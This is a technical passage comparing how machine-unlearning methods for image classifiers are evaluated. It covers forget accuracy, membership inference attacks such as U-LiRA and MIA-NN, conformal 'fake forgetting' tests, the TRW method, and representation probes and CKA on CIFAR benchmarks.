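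Accuracy is more informative when the task is harder or when the correct forget accuracy is not zero. Kim and colleagues found that random labels and SalUn, which both had high AGL scores on CIFAR-10, did much worse on ImageNet-1K. When Golatkar and colleagues put only 100 images of a CIFAR-10 class in the forget set, hiding misclassified all of them, compared with 19.3% for the retrained model, and also misclassified the thousands of other images in the class. Hiding's average gap was 32.3 points, compared with 6.5 for the original model with no unlearning.

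### Sea: a different winner under each rule

Sub-classes are another case in which the target is not zero, and the choice of ranking rule matters most there. Foster and colleagues removed the sea sub-class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-20. They published forget accuracy, retain accuracy and the percentage of forget images that a membership attack identifies as training images. They did not publish average gaps, so the two gap columns below are calculated from their table.

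| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Average gap, accuracies only | Attack score | Average gap, attack included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 91.47% | 81.30% | 0 | 52.09% | 0 |
| Original model | 96.27% | 82.37% | 2.9 | 90.80% | 14.9 |
| UNSIR | 95.49% | 80.82% | 2.3 | 80.44% | 11.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.69% | 72.50% | 8.8 | 62.82% | 9.4 |
| SSD | 75.35% | 81.72% | 8.3 | 21.80% | 15.6 |
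| Bad Teacher | 75.13% | 81.22% | 8.2 | 0.00% | 22.8 |
| Random labels | 46.78% | 81.05% | 22.5 | 4.45% | 30.9 |

Ranking the five methods by lowest forget accuracy puts random labels first by a wide margin and UNSIR last. Ranking them by the average gap in the two accuracies swaps these two, and the original model, which has forgotten nothing, would come second. Someone who knew only these two accuracies would have little reason to run any method but UNSIR.

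Even UNSIR's lead over the original model is doubtful, because its forget accuracy is only 0.78 points below the original's and its results had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs. UNSIR may have scored well because it barely changed how the network labels sea images.

Including the attack in the average moves fine-tuning from fourth among the five methods to first, because its attack score is the closest to the retrained model's. An unweighted average gives the most influence to whichever score varies most, whether or not that score matters most to the owner. Here that score is the attack, where the methods' gaps from the retrained model range from 10.7 to 52.1 points, compared with 0.1 to 8.8 for retain accuracy. Few owners would choose fine-tuning on these figures, because it loses by far the most accuracy on the remaining classes, scoring 8.8 points below the retrained model.

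Foster and colleagues define a good result as an attack score that matches the retrained model's. They suspect that the very low attack scores of random labels and Bad Teacher on this sub-class are a sign of the Streisand effect. They concede that researchers have not settled what a good attack score is, so it is hard to say which method is best.

### Rocket: the order turns round

The same paper's results for the rocket sub-class give context for UNSIR's success. The retrained ResNet-18 labelled only 10.74% of rockets correctly, so a method has to change the original model a great deal to match the retrained one. The gaps are again calculated from the published scores.

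| Model | Forget accuracy | Average gap, accuracies only | Average gap, attack included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 10.74% | 0 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 6.41% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| SSD | 2.17% | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Random labels | 0.76% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.75% | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| UNSIR | 59.20% | 24.4 | 26.2 |
| Original model | 79.34% | 34.8 | 51.7 |

UNSIR ranks first on the sea but last on rockets, where it left 59.20% of images correctly labelled, 48 points above the target. It was conservative on both sub-classes, which worked for the sea, where the retrained model differs little from the original, but not for rockets, where the difference is large. The random-labels method lowered forget accuracy sharply on both, ending within ten points of the target for rockets but 45 points below it for the sea.

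Averaged over the two sub-classes, the accuracy gaps are 5.2 points for Bad Teacher, 6.5 for SSD, 6.9 for fine-tuning, 13.3 for UNSIR, 13.8 for random labels and 18.9 for the original model. The original model ranks last, as it should, because the two sub-classes have very different targets. A paper that tests only one sub-class can at least report the original model's gap beside the others, so that readers can see how much each method reduced it.

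### An almost perfect match with the wrong attack score

Newer results for the same sub-class have a method with almost no gap in accuracy. The method of Cheng and colleagues, MU-Mis, needs only the forget set. For each forget image, it makes the correct class's score less sensitive to small changes in the pixels, and the score of a randomly chosen other class more sensitive. They trained their networks differently from Foster and colleagues, and their retrained model labelled 80.93% of sea images correctly. These are five of the 13 methods in their comparison, with the average gaps they published:

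| Model | Forget accuracy | Average gap, three accuracies | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 80.93% | 0 | 51.61% |
| Original model | 97.66% | 5.94 | 91.81% |
| MU-Mis | 81.00% | 0.20 | 1.25% |
| SalUn | 81.00% | 1.11 | 13.40% |
| Bad Teacher | 81.00% | 1.38 | 15.00% |
| SCRUB | 88.17% | 2.58 | 57.07% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.00% | 3.83 | 58.08% |

MU-Mis has the smallest average gap of the 13 methods, and its forget accuracy is within a tenth of a point of the target, but its attack score is 50 points too low. SalUn and Bad Teacher also match the forget accuracy almost exactly and miss the attack score by more than 36 points. SCRUB and fine-tuning miss the forget accuracy by about seven points, but their attack scores are within seven points of the retrained model's. If the average included the attack as a fourth score, the gap would be 12.7 points for MU-Mis and 3.3 for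 SCRUB.

Cheng and colleagues read the low attack score as good privacy protection and report that a second kind of attack gave results close to the retrained model's. But in their table, the best accuracy is the one closest to the retrained model's, while the best score on the first attack is simply the lowest. If an unusually low forget accuracy can reveal that an owner removed something, an unusually low attack score may too.

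In the same comparison, four methods have a larger average gap than the original model's 5.94 points, so by this measure, leaving the model unchanged would have been better than using any of them.

### What a mismatch proves and a match does not

Accuracy also doesn't show which images a model gets wrong. Two networks that each mislabel 12% of the retained test images may make the same mistakes, or entirely different ones and disagree on 24% of the images. The average gap is zero either way. *SUPREME* (2026), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, includes two finer measures. Activation distance compares the final-layer outputs of the unlearned and retrained models image by image, and layer-wise distance compares their weights.

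Activation distance can reveal differences between models with equal accuracy, but it compares only their final outputs. Layer-wise distance compares their weights layer by layer, and a distance of zero would show that the two models are identical. In practice it is never zero, because the weights also depend on the random seed, and Jeon and colleagues consider weight comparisons unreliable for this reason.

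Golatkar and colleagues proved an inequality that holds for any test computed from a model's weights, including accuracy. If a method's forget accuracies are distributed differently from those of retrained models, the weights must be distributed differently too, so the method has not reproduced retraining. UNSIR's 59.20% accuracy on rockets is enough to show that it has not. If the accuracies agree, the inequality gives no upper limit on how much the weights differ. Hiding, for example, matches the accuracy of retrained models almost perfectly but leaves every layer before the last unchanged.

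A mismatch with the retrained models is evidence against a method only if it is larger than chance would produce. The retrained models' forget accuracy on the sea images had a standard deviation of 1.92 points, so a two-point difference from their average may be due to chance. A mismatch also counts against a method only if the owner wants the network that retraining would have produced, rather than one that never gives a particular answer.

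## Membership attacks and the pattern of outputs

Membership inference attacks use the network's confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. Networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on than about new ones. In a benchmark, the researcher runs the attack to test whether the forget images still look like training images, judging only by the network's outputs.

### The simple attack

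Most papers on class forgetting use some version of the same cheap attack. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, set it up like this:

1. Run equal numbers of retain images and test images through the unlearned model. The retain images are known members of the training set, and the test images are known non-members.
2. Record how confident the model is about each image. Other versions record the loss, or the entropy of the probabilities.
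3. Fit a simple classifier that separates members from non-members using these values.
4. Apply the classifier to the forget set and report the share of images it labels as members.

For a ResNet-18 retrained without a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the attack still labelled 86.9% of the removed images as members. The retrained model classifies most new images correctly and is usually confident, so the attack labels a typical unseen image as a training image. The attack labelled 92.0% of the removed images as members after fine-tuning and 57.6% after SalUn.

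Shi and colleagues write that a lower score means more effective unlearning. By that rule, SalUn beats the retrained model by 29 points. They mark low scores as better in one table and high scores as better in another, for the same models and figures.

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, a comparison of 18 unlearning methods, use a different design that needs no known members. They compute the model's loss on the forget images and on an equal number of unseen validation images, and train a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. They repeat this ten times, each time testing on a tenth of the images that the regression has not seen. If a is the average accuracy, their score is

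indiscernibility = 1 − |2a − 1|

which is 1 when the attack does no better than a coin toss. The absolute value is there because an accuracy of 30% is as informative as one of 70%, since an attacker could simply reverse every guess.

In *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, Di, Yu and colleagues (2024) also separate forget images from unseen ones directly. Their attack was 50.7% accurate on a ResNet-18 retrained after a random 10% of CIFAR-10 was removed. Shi and colleagues reported 86.9% for the same kind of model after the same kind of request.

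### Scores near 0% and scores near 100%

The figures differ even more when a whole CIFAR-10 class is removed. Yong and colleagues reported 26.3% for a retrained ResNet-18 and treated lower scores as stronger forgetting. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny reported 100% for the retrained model and 0.02% for the original, averaged over all ten classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's score is apparently the share of forget images that the attack labels as non-members, so comparing the two results requires subtracting it from 100%. After that subtraction, the two retrained models still differ by 26 points.

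Part of the difference may come from the value the attack uses. A model retrained without automobiles gives the label "automobile" almost no probability, so its loss on every automobile is very high, and an attack that uses the loss will classify them all as non-members. But the same model may give "truck" a very high probability for an automobile, and an attack that uses the highest probability or the entropy could then classify that image as a member. For a whole class, the loss-based attack provides little information beyond forget accuracy, because both depend on the probability of the forgotten label.

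Published attack scores for sub-classes also disagree. For the sea sub-class of CIFAR-20, Chundawat and colleagues reported a score of 0.88 for their retrained model, while Foster and colleagues reported 52% for theirs.

The training procedures differed, but the balance between members and non-members could also matter, since there are 49,500 retain images and only 10,000 test images. An attack classifier that finds no difference between the two groups, and trains on all the images without correcting for the imbalance, will do best by labelling every image a member. A method that scored 50% would look nearly perfect beside one of these retrained models and 38 points too low beside the other, so an attack score means little unless the same paper reports the retrained model's score under the same attack.

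### Detecting the class instead of the membership

Attacks that compare forget images with test images from other classes have a more serious problem. If the forget set contains only deer and the non-members contain no deer, the attack can succeed by recognising deer.

Di and colleagues' results show this. After the removal of one CIFAR-10 class, the attack accuracy for the retrained model rose to 99.35%, even though the model had never trained on images of that class. They say they expected this because the forget and test images come from different distributions, such as fruits and non-fruits. All the unlearning methods they tested scored between 98.1% and 100%. Fine-tuning scored 99.15%, almost the same as retraining, although the fine-tuned model still labelled 60.4% of the forget images correctly.

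The paper also reports the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the losses on forget and test images. On balanced groups, an attack that sets one threshold on the loss can reach an accuracy of at most (1 + KS)/2. For fine-tuning, KS was 0.7975, which gives a limit of about 90%. The reported attack was much more accurate than that, so it probably used the full list of class probabilities. Even the original model would fail a test that uses this list, because it predicts "deer" for deer images and other classes for the rest.

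One remedy is to take the non-members from the same class, comparing the 5,000 training images of deer with the 1,000 test images of deer. A retrained model has seen neither group, so the attack should do no better than chance. However, this tests whether the model remembers particular photographs, not whether it can still recognise deer. An original model that generalised very well could pass without any unlearning.

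### A likelihood ratio for each image

The simple attack applies one rule to all images, although some are harder than others. As Di and colleagues point out, a model can be wrong about a difficult image it trained on and right about an easy one it has never seen. The unlearning likelihood ratio attack, or U-LiRA, therefore builds a separate comparison for each image x:

1. Train many networks on different parts of the data, so that some train on x and others don't.
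2. Run the unlearning method on networks that trained on x, with x in the forget set.
3. Record the probability p that each network gives the correct label of x, usually converted to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which is closer to a normal distribution.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the values from networks that unlearned x, and another to the values from networks that never had it.
5. Compute φ for the network under attack and compare how likely it is under each distribution:

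Λ(x) = N(φ; μ_u, σ_u²) / N(φ; μ_r, σ_r²)

Here u stands for the networks that unlearned x and r for those that never trained on it. If Λ is above 1, the attacker guesses that the network once trained on x. Perfect unlearning would make the two distributions identical and leave the attacker with 50% accuracy.

Suppose networks that never trained on a photograph of a frog give "frog" a probability of about 60%, and unlearned networks give it about 20%. Under the simple attack, a probability of 22% would suggest that the photograph was not in the training set, while under U-LiRA it would suggest that the photograph was unlearned, because networks that never trained on it give "frog" a higher probability.

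The comparison takes a lot of compute. Cadet and colleagues train 64 networks and apply each unlearning method to ten random forget sets per network, producing 640 unlearned models. They also tune each method in 32 searches of 200 trials, which adds 6,400 unlearning runs. Di and colleagues needed about 14 minutes to retrain a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and one to two minutes to unlearn with fine-tuning or random labels. At those speeds, training the 64 networks would take 15 hours, and the unlearning runs would take six to ten days per method. Cadet and colleagues run U-LiRA only on methods that have already passed the simple attack.

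Even a strong attack can score far below 100% on images the model was trained on. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny used RMIA, another attack that needs many reference networks (128 in these experiments), on a ResNet-18 that had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen forget image above a randomly chosen test image. It was 50.0% for the retrained model and 52.1% for fine-tuning. When the attack compared test images with images the retrained model had trained on, it reached only 64.2%. Fine-tuning's 2.1 points of leakage are therefore about a seventh of the attack's 14.2-point range above chance, rather than a twenty-fifth of the 50 points between chance and a perfect score.

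### The Streisand effect

A forget set can also stand out because the model is unusually unsure about it. Golatkar and colleagues showed this with the entropy of the output probabilities,

H(x) = −Σ p_k(x) log p_k(x)

With ten classes and natural logarithms, H is zero when the model is certain of one label and 2.30 when it gives each label a probability of 10%. The original model was as confident about the forget images as about the rest of its training data, so its entropy on them was low. A model that had never trained on them was less confident, and its entropy varied from image to image.

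After a model was trained with random labels, its entropies for the forget images clustered near the value for pure guessing. Random labels push a model toward equal probabilities because these give the lowest average loss when every label is equally likely. Neither the original model nor the retrained one showed this pattern. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that such a method can reveal more about the forgotten images than the original model did.

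An attack that treats confidence as a sign of membership will label nearly all of these images as non-members, which could explain the very low scores of random labels and Bad Teacher on the sea sub-class. An attacker who knows how uncertain the model normally is could easily pick out such images.

### Distances between whole outputs

Activation distance involves no guess about membership. It is commonly the average straight-line distance between the unlearned and retrained models' lists of probabilities, p_u(x) and p_r(x), over a set S of images:

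activation distance = (1/|S|) Σ ‖p_u(x) − p_r(x)‖₂

The zero retrain forgetting score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the unlearned model with a random network, but the same divergence can compare it with the retrained model instead. Suppose the retrained model gives an image of an automobile a 90% probability of being a truck and 10% of being a ship, and the unlearned model gives it 10% and 90%. Both models have a forget accuracy of zero on this image. The activation distance between them is 1.13, out of a possible 1.41, and their Jensen–Shannon divergence in base 2 is 0.53, out of a possible 1.

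Both distances are likely to be above zero even between two networks retrained with different random seeds. A paper that also reports these distances gives readers a baseline for judging the others.

Di and colleagues compare the distribution of losses over the whole forget set with the distribution over test images. Their Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the losses on one set would have to change to match those on the other. When nearly all the forget images have higher losses than the test images, it is roughly the difference between the two average losses. Since the loss is −log p, this difference gives a rough idea of the typical probability that a model assigns to the forgotten label. The last column of the table gives this estimate, calculated from their published distances.

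| Model, one CIFAR-10 class removed | Forget accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Typical probability of the forgotten label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.00% | 9.56 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Random labels | 0.01% | 6.40 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Negative gradient | 0.07% | 15.29 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 70.99 | 1 × 10⁻³¹ |

The SCRUB model and the retrained model have the same forget accuracy, and their attack accuracies differ by less than one point. But SCRUB makes the forgotten label far less probable than retraining does, so anyone who can read the exact probabilities could tell the SCRUB model from one trained without the class.

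### A conformal test for near misses

A model may get an image wrong and still consider the correct label quite likely. Shi and colleagues look for such near misses with conformal prediction, a technique that replaces the single predicted label with a set of plausible ones. They set aside 2,000 CIFAR-10 images that the model has not seen and compute 1 − p for the correct label of each. The threshold q̂ is the value that 95% of these scores do not exceed. The prediction set for a new image is then

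C(x) = { k : 1 − p_k(x) < q̂ }

For a retrained model in the random-forgetting test, q̂ was 0.883, so the prediction set included every label with a probability above 11.7%. If that model gave an image of a cat a 70% probability of being a dog and a 20% probability of being a cat, the image would count as forgotten when measured by accuracy, but "cat" would still be in the set. Shi and colleagues call this "fake forgetting".

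With a random 10% of CIFAR-10 as the forget set, the model unlearned by fine-tuning misclassified 192 of the 5,000 images, but 112 of those (58.3%) still had the correct label in their prediction set. The same was true of 173 of the 380 images misclassified after unlearning with random labels (45.5%), and 132 of the 431 misclassified by the retrained model (30.6%).

The retrained model's 30.6% is a baseline for interpreting the other figures, although Shi and colleagues do not describe it as fake forgetting. That model never trained on the forgotten images, so some near misses are normal, and only a share above the retrained model's is evidence of incomplete forgetting. When half of the data had to be forgotten, the retrained model's share rose to 57.3%. The share is also misleading for methods that forget almost nothing. SSD misclassified only 25 of the 5,000 images, and the set contained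 the correct label for two of them. The resulting 8% looks excellent, but the model still labelled 99.5% of the forget set correctly.

To take the size of the sets into account, Shi and colleagues propose the conformal ratio:

CR = (share of sets that contain the correct label) / (average number of labels per set)

They suggest aiming for the retrained model's ratio to protect privacy, and for the lowest ratio on the forget set to remove a bias. For random forgetting, the new score changes how the methods rank by closeness to retraining. Random labels ranked second of 11 methods on forget accuracy but fourth on the new score, while SalUn rose from fourth to first.

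The test works much less well for whole classes. These are some of the results for one CIFAR-10 class, including MUNBa, which treats forgetting and preserving accuracy as a bargaining problem:

| Model | Forget accuracy, training images | Average set size | Conformal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% | 10.00 | 0.100 |
| Random labels | 0% | 9.99 | 0.100 |
| Negative gradient | 15.4% | 10.00 | 0.100 |
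| MUNBa | 42.1% | 8.97 | 0.111 |
| SCRUB | 67.8% | 3.87 | 0.290 |
| SSD | 98.8% | 1.03 | 0.966 |

The retrained model's sets contain all ten labels, including the correct one, so every image would count as recoverable by the definition of fake forgetting. But a set of all ten labels gives an attacker no information. The sets are so large because the forgotten class has its own threshold, q̂. The retrained model gives the correct label almost no probability on any calibration image from that class, so q̂ rises to 1 and every label qualifies.

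The same thing happens if only slightly more than 5% of the calibration images have a near-zero probability for the correct label. That explains how MUNBa can label 42.1% of the forgotten class correctly and still have nearly the same ratio as the retrained model. In a sub-class test on CIFAR-20, another method, LoTUS, matched the retrained model's ratio of 0.050 but labelled 92.6% of the forgotten training images correctly, compared with 2.4% for the retrained model. For these requests, forget accuracy shows failures that the conformal ratio does not show.

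Shi and colleagues also turn the test into a training method, CPU, which adds a term to an existing method's loss:

L = max{ q̄ − (1 − p_y(x)), −0.01 }

Here q̄ is a threshold computed from a separate calibration set, and p_y is the probability of the correct label. The term falls as p_y falls, until the label is just outside the prediction set. Adding the term to fine-tuning with a weight of 0.5 reduced the average gap across forget, retain and test accuracy from 2.2 to 1.47 points in the random CIFAR-10 test. Adding it to retraining with a weight of 1, however, raised the share of misclassified forget images from 8.6% to 17.7%, so the model no longer behaved like one that had never seen them.

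### Which wrong answer the model gives

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny based an attack on the way a retrained model labels automobiles as trucks. It is called MIA-NN, where NN stands for nearest neighbour, and uses only test images:

1. Take a retrained model and one of the remaining classes, such as truck. Record the "truck" score, before softmax, for test images of trucks and for test images of the other remaining classes.
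2. Train a binary classifier to separate trucks from the rest using this one number.
3. Apply the classifier to test images of automobiles and note the share that it accepts as trucks.
4. Repeat this for every remaining class and average over several retrained models. The class with the highest share is the nearest neighbour.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the unlearned model, for the nearest neighbour only, and compare the two shares.

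The retrained models' share was 89.6% for automobile and truck, 75.0% for beaver and shrew in CIFAR-100, and 73.9% for the handwritten digits 8 and 3. MIA-NN measures whether the forgotten class ends up where retraining would put it. Despite its name, it does not decide whether a particular image was in the training set. It needs retrained models to find the neighbour and the target, so it suits a benchmark better than a real attacker.

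The dissertation also includes a small version of U-LiRA, in which an attacker tries to tell three unlearned ResNet-18 models from three retrained ones. Both kinds process the same images, so the attacker gains nothing by recognising the class, and 50% remains the right target even when a whole class is forgotten. Three models of each kind give only a rough estimate of how much outputs normally vary, and the dissertation reports no error ranges for the results.

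The table compares these tests with the simple attack on CIFAR-10. It includes ℓ1-sparse, which fine-tunes the model while pushing many weights towards zero, and TRW, the dissertation's own method.

| Model | Simple attack (target 100%) | MIA-NN, automobile as truck (target 89.6%) | U-LiRA (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRW | 97.65% | 82.1% | 71.12% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.53% | 75.7% | 72.57% |
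| SCRUB | 85.01% | 8.8% | 71.91% |
| Random labels | 94.99% | 34.3% | 96.79% |
| SalUn | 96.33% | 5.2% | 97.50% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 100% | 9.1% | 98.32% |

ℓ1-sparse matches the retrained model exactly on the simple attack but is the easiest method to detect with U-LiRA. SalUn and TRW are 1.3 points apart on the simple attack and 77 points apart on MIA-NN. The two newer tests do not always agree with each other either. SCRUB does badly on MIA-NN but scores within a point of TRW on U-LiRA.

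### Reweighting the remaining probabilities

TRW, short for Tilted ReWeighting, trains the model to give the wrong answers that a retrained model would probably give. It starts from the same targets as DELETE, the original model's probabilities rescaled without the forgotten class y_f:

p̃(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(y_f | x)), for y ≠ y_f

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that this is not enough, because retrained models favour similar classes much more strongly. TRW therefore multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the class's similarity to the forgotten one, and rescales the results to sum to one:

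q(y | x) = p̃(y | x) exp(β s_y) / Σ_j p̃(j | x) exp(β s_j)

The similarity s_y is the cosine of the angle between the two classes' rows of weights in the final layer, and β is 10 in all experiments. Suppose the rescaled probabilities for an automobile are 50% truck, 30% ship and 20% cat, with similarities of 0.2, 0 and −0.1. The factors are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, and the new probabilities are about 91%, 7% and 2%.

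The formula has a justification beyond the example, because q is the closest distribution to the original model's output in Kullback–Leibler divergence among all distributions over the remaining classes with a given average similarity to the forgotten class. The right average is unknown without a retrained model, so the method uses β instead. It then fine-tunes the model towards q on the forget images and towards the correct labels on the retain images.

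Over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, TRW reached a forget accuracy of 0% and a retain accuracy of 94.28%, compared with 94.83% for retraining. According to the dissertation's summary, TRW reduced the gap to retrained models by 46% on MIA-NN and 19% on U-LiRA, relative to the best earlier method. The 46% matches TRW's lead over fine-tuning in the table. The 19% matches a variant that changes only two randomly chosen layers and scored 67.72% on U-LiRA, where TRW itself was less than one point better than SCRUB.

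TRW's good result on MIA-NN is also somewhat expected, since the method pushes forgotten images towards similar classes and the test measures whether they end up in the most similar one. U-LiRA is a more independent check, and under it an attacker could still identify the unlearned models at a rate well above chance. This may be because TRW uses the same similarity scores for every image of a class. An automobile photographed beside the sea gets the same extra push towards "truck" as one on a building site, whereas a retrained model might classify the first as a ship. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny suggests similarity scores for individual images as a next step.

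## Looking for the class inside the network

U-LiRA and MIA-NN use only a network's output scores. Someone who has the weights can also examine the representations from which the final layer computes those scores. If deer images still form a separate group there, they can train a new final layer to label them, even if the old one no longer does. But a network that never trained on deer may also group them together, so such a group does not by itself show that unlearning failed.

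### Probes, class centres and CKA

A linear probe is a new final layer trained on frozen representations. The researcher discards W and b, keeps φ fixed, and trains the new layer on the full training set, including the forget set with its original labels. The probe's accuracy on the forgotten class shows how well a linear classifier can separate that class from the rest. Deleting the class's output row doesn't affect this test, because the probe replaces the whole layer.

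Nearest-class-centre classification needs no training. It averages the representations of each class's training images to get a centre μ_k, and gives a new image the label of the closest centre:

ŷ(x) = argmin_k ‖φ(x) − μ_k‖

The centre test is one kind of linear classifier, so a well-trained probe usually does at least as well. The test gives high accuracy only if the images of a class gather around a common point.

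Both tests use labelled images of the forgotten class, so some of the accuracy comes from what the new classifier learns about deer during the test, using features the network may have learned from horses and dogs.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two networks and uses no labels. Both networks process the same n images. For each network, the researcher subtracts the average representation and builds an n-by-n table of similarities, in which each entry is the product of two images' representations. If X and Y hold the representations from the two networks, one image per row, then

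CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The formula multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the overall size of each table. The result is 1 if the similarities between images are the same in both networks, up to a constant factor, and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating or rescaling all the representations in one network does not change the result, which is useful because two training runs rarely put the same feature in the same position of the vector.

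### Equal outputs, different representations

Yong and colleagues prove that an unlearned network can give the same scores as a retrained one on every image in the dataset and still represent the forget set differently. The proof constructs an example. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, W turns 512 numbers into ten scores, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on any score. Let z₀ be a vector in one of these directions, so that Wz₀ = 0. Now take the retrained network and add z₀ to the representation of every forget image:

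W(φ(x) + z₀) = Wφ(x) + Wz₀ = Wφ(x)

The scores stay the same, but the forget set has moved, and a linear measurement along z₀ can detect the move.

Yong and colleagues call the theorem modest. It shows that such a network can exist, but an experiment is needed to show whether unlearning methods produce anything like it. The example also shows a limit of CKA. If computed on the forget set alone, CKA would be exactly 1, because it subtracts the average representation, which removes a shift that all the forget images share.

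### Ten retrained networks as the reference

For the main experiment, Yong and colleagues removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They retrained ten networks with different random seeds, and an eleventh as a control. The CKA figures below are averages over comparisons with the first ten. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the forget set.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Forget-set CKA | Retain-set CKA | Probe accuracy on forget set |
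|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained model | 0% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
| Original model | 98.65% | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
| Random labels (Amnesiac) | 0% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.2% |

All four methods match the retrained model's forget accuracy. But SSD closes only about a tenth of the gap in forget-set CKA between the original model and the control, and the other three end up further from the retrained models than the original was. UNSIR's very low figures reflect general damage, since its retain accuracy was only 27.6%.

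Retrained networks also differ from one another, so Yong and colleagues worked out how much difference to expect. Forget-set CKA ranged from 0.777 to 0.836 among the ten retrained networks. They resampled these networks 10,000 times and counted a mismatch as detected if a model fell outside the retrained range in at least 95% of the resamples. When they applied this rule to six measurements, SCRUB, random labels, SSD, UNSIR and Boundary Shrink failed on all six, while the control passed five and was inconclusive on one.

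Two of the six measurements compare the direction in which unlearning and retraining move the average representation of a set of images away from its position in the original model. On the forget set, the cosine between the two moves was 0.925 for SCRUB and 0.956 for the control. On the retain set, it was −0.280 for SCRUB, −0.336 for SSD and 0.543 for the control. SCRUB also moved the retained images' representations more than four times as far as retraining did.

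The high values on the forget set are weaker evidence of a match than they seem, because both moves start from the original model's average for the class, which alone makes them similar. If the three averages were equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine between the moves would be 0.5. The negative values on the retain set are stronger evidence of a mismatch, and they concern images that unlearning was supposed to leave unchanged.

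### Why CKA and the probe disagree

By CKA, SCRUB is less similar to the retrained models than the original model is, yet its probe result is within a point of the control's. The two tests measure different properties. Every image in this forget set belongs to one class. If that class is airplanes, forget-set CKA compares how the networks arrange airplane images relative to each other, such as whether planes over water lie closer together than planes over land. The probe measures how easily a linear classifier can separate airplanes from the other nine classes.

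This may also explain why random labels give the odd combination of a CKA of 0.087 and a probe accuracy of 74.7%. Training with random labels pushes all the airplanes towards the same near-uniform output, which could pack them into one tight and unusual cluster. The remaining differences between airplanes would then be mostly noise, but the cluster would be easy for the probe to find.

A low CKA therefore shows that a method did not reproduce retraining, but not that the class is still recognisable. For SSD and random labels, the probe results support the claim in the paper's title that the class is "not gone". For SCRUB on CIFAR-10, they suggest that a linear classifier can recover about as much of the class as it can from a network never trained on it.

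Yong and colleagues also used a version of the relearn-time test to check whether the mismatch has practical consequences. They trained each network on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until it labelled at least 90% of that class's test images correctly. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached that threshold, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs and ended with 79% to 83% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 36% to 58% for the retrained networks. SCRUB took only four or five, but its accuracy on the other classes dropped to zero, so it was probably giving every image the same label. Random labels never reached the threshold in three runs, despite its high probe accuracy.

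The paper limits its findings to whole classes, and the range from ten retrained networks exists only for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. For CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the other architectures, Yong and colleagues compared each method with a single retrained network and treat the results as qualitative. A model passes the test if it falls inside the retrained range, but passing does not prove that it has forgotten. The choice of layer also matters, because even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one in the first three of the four blocks they examined. SVCCA, an older similarity measure, made the unlearned models look closer to the retrained one than CKA did.

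The CIFAR-10 networks, including the retrained ones, also started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. This could make the retrained networks more alike than random starts would, and the range too narrow. How much this matters is hard to say, but SCRUB and random labels are far outside the range. Computing time is less of an obstacle at this scale, since retraining all ten networks took just under one hour on one GPU.

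### A retrained network also separates the class

Gao and colleagues ran probes and the centre test on many more class selections. They removed one or three classes from CIFAR-10 and one or ten from CIFAR-100, and averaged each setting over five to ten selections. Each cell gives test accuracy on the forgotten classes, first for the linear probe and then for the nearest class centre.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes |
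|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% / 94.0% | 94.0% / 93.9% | 75.0% / 75.0% | 75.9% / 75.7% |
| Retrained model | 77.4% / 47.1% | 67.3% / 37.1% | 85.2% / 70.4% | 60.9% / 43.2% |
| Random labels | 92.5% / 80.3% | 90.3% / 73.2% | 79.0% / 87.2% | 72.1% / 62.2% |
| SalUn | 92.6% / 93.7% | 89.6% / 68.5% | 77.8% / 85.6% | 72.7% / 63.3% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% / 62.7% | 70.6% / 49.4% | 73.6% / 71.0% | 67.6% / 59.2% |
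| SCRUB | 74.8% / 55.3% | 78.2% / 47.5% | 72.4% / 72.4% | 66.9% / 53.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% / 52.0% | 73.9% / 59.2% | 67.2% / 41.4% | 62.3% / 41.2% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that a simple probe often recovers nearly the original accuracy on a class that an unlearned model seems to have forgotten. For one CIFAR-10 class, the random-labels method leaves a probe accuracy of 92.5%, 1.5 points below the original model. SCRUB leaves 74.8%, but a probe reaches 77.4% on a network that never trained on the class (second row of the table), so SCRUB's result is no evidence that the network retains anything from the forget set.

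This happens because features transfer between classes. A network that learns to tell trucks from ships and birds from frogs acquires detectors for wheels, wings and backgrounds, and a new final layer can combine them to recognise an automobile or an airplane. Gao and colleagues give the same explanation for their retrained models.

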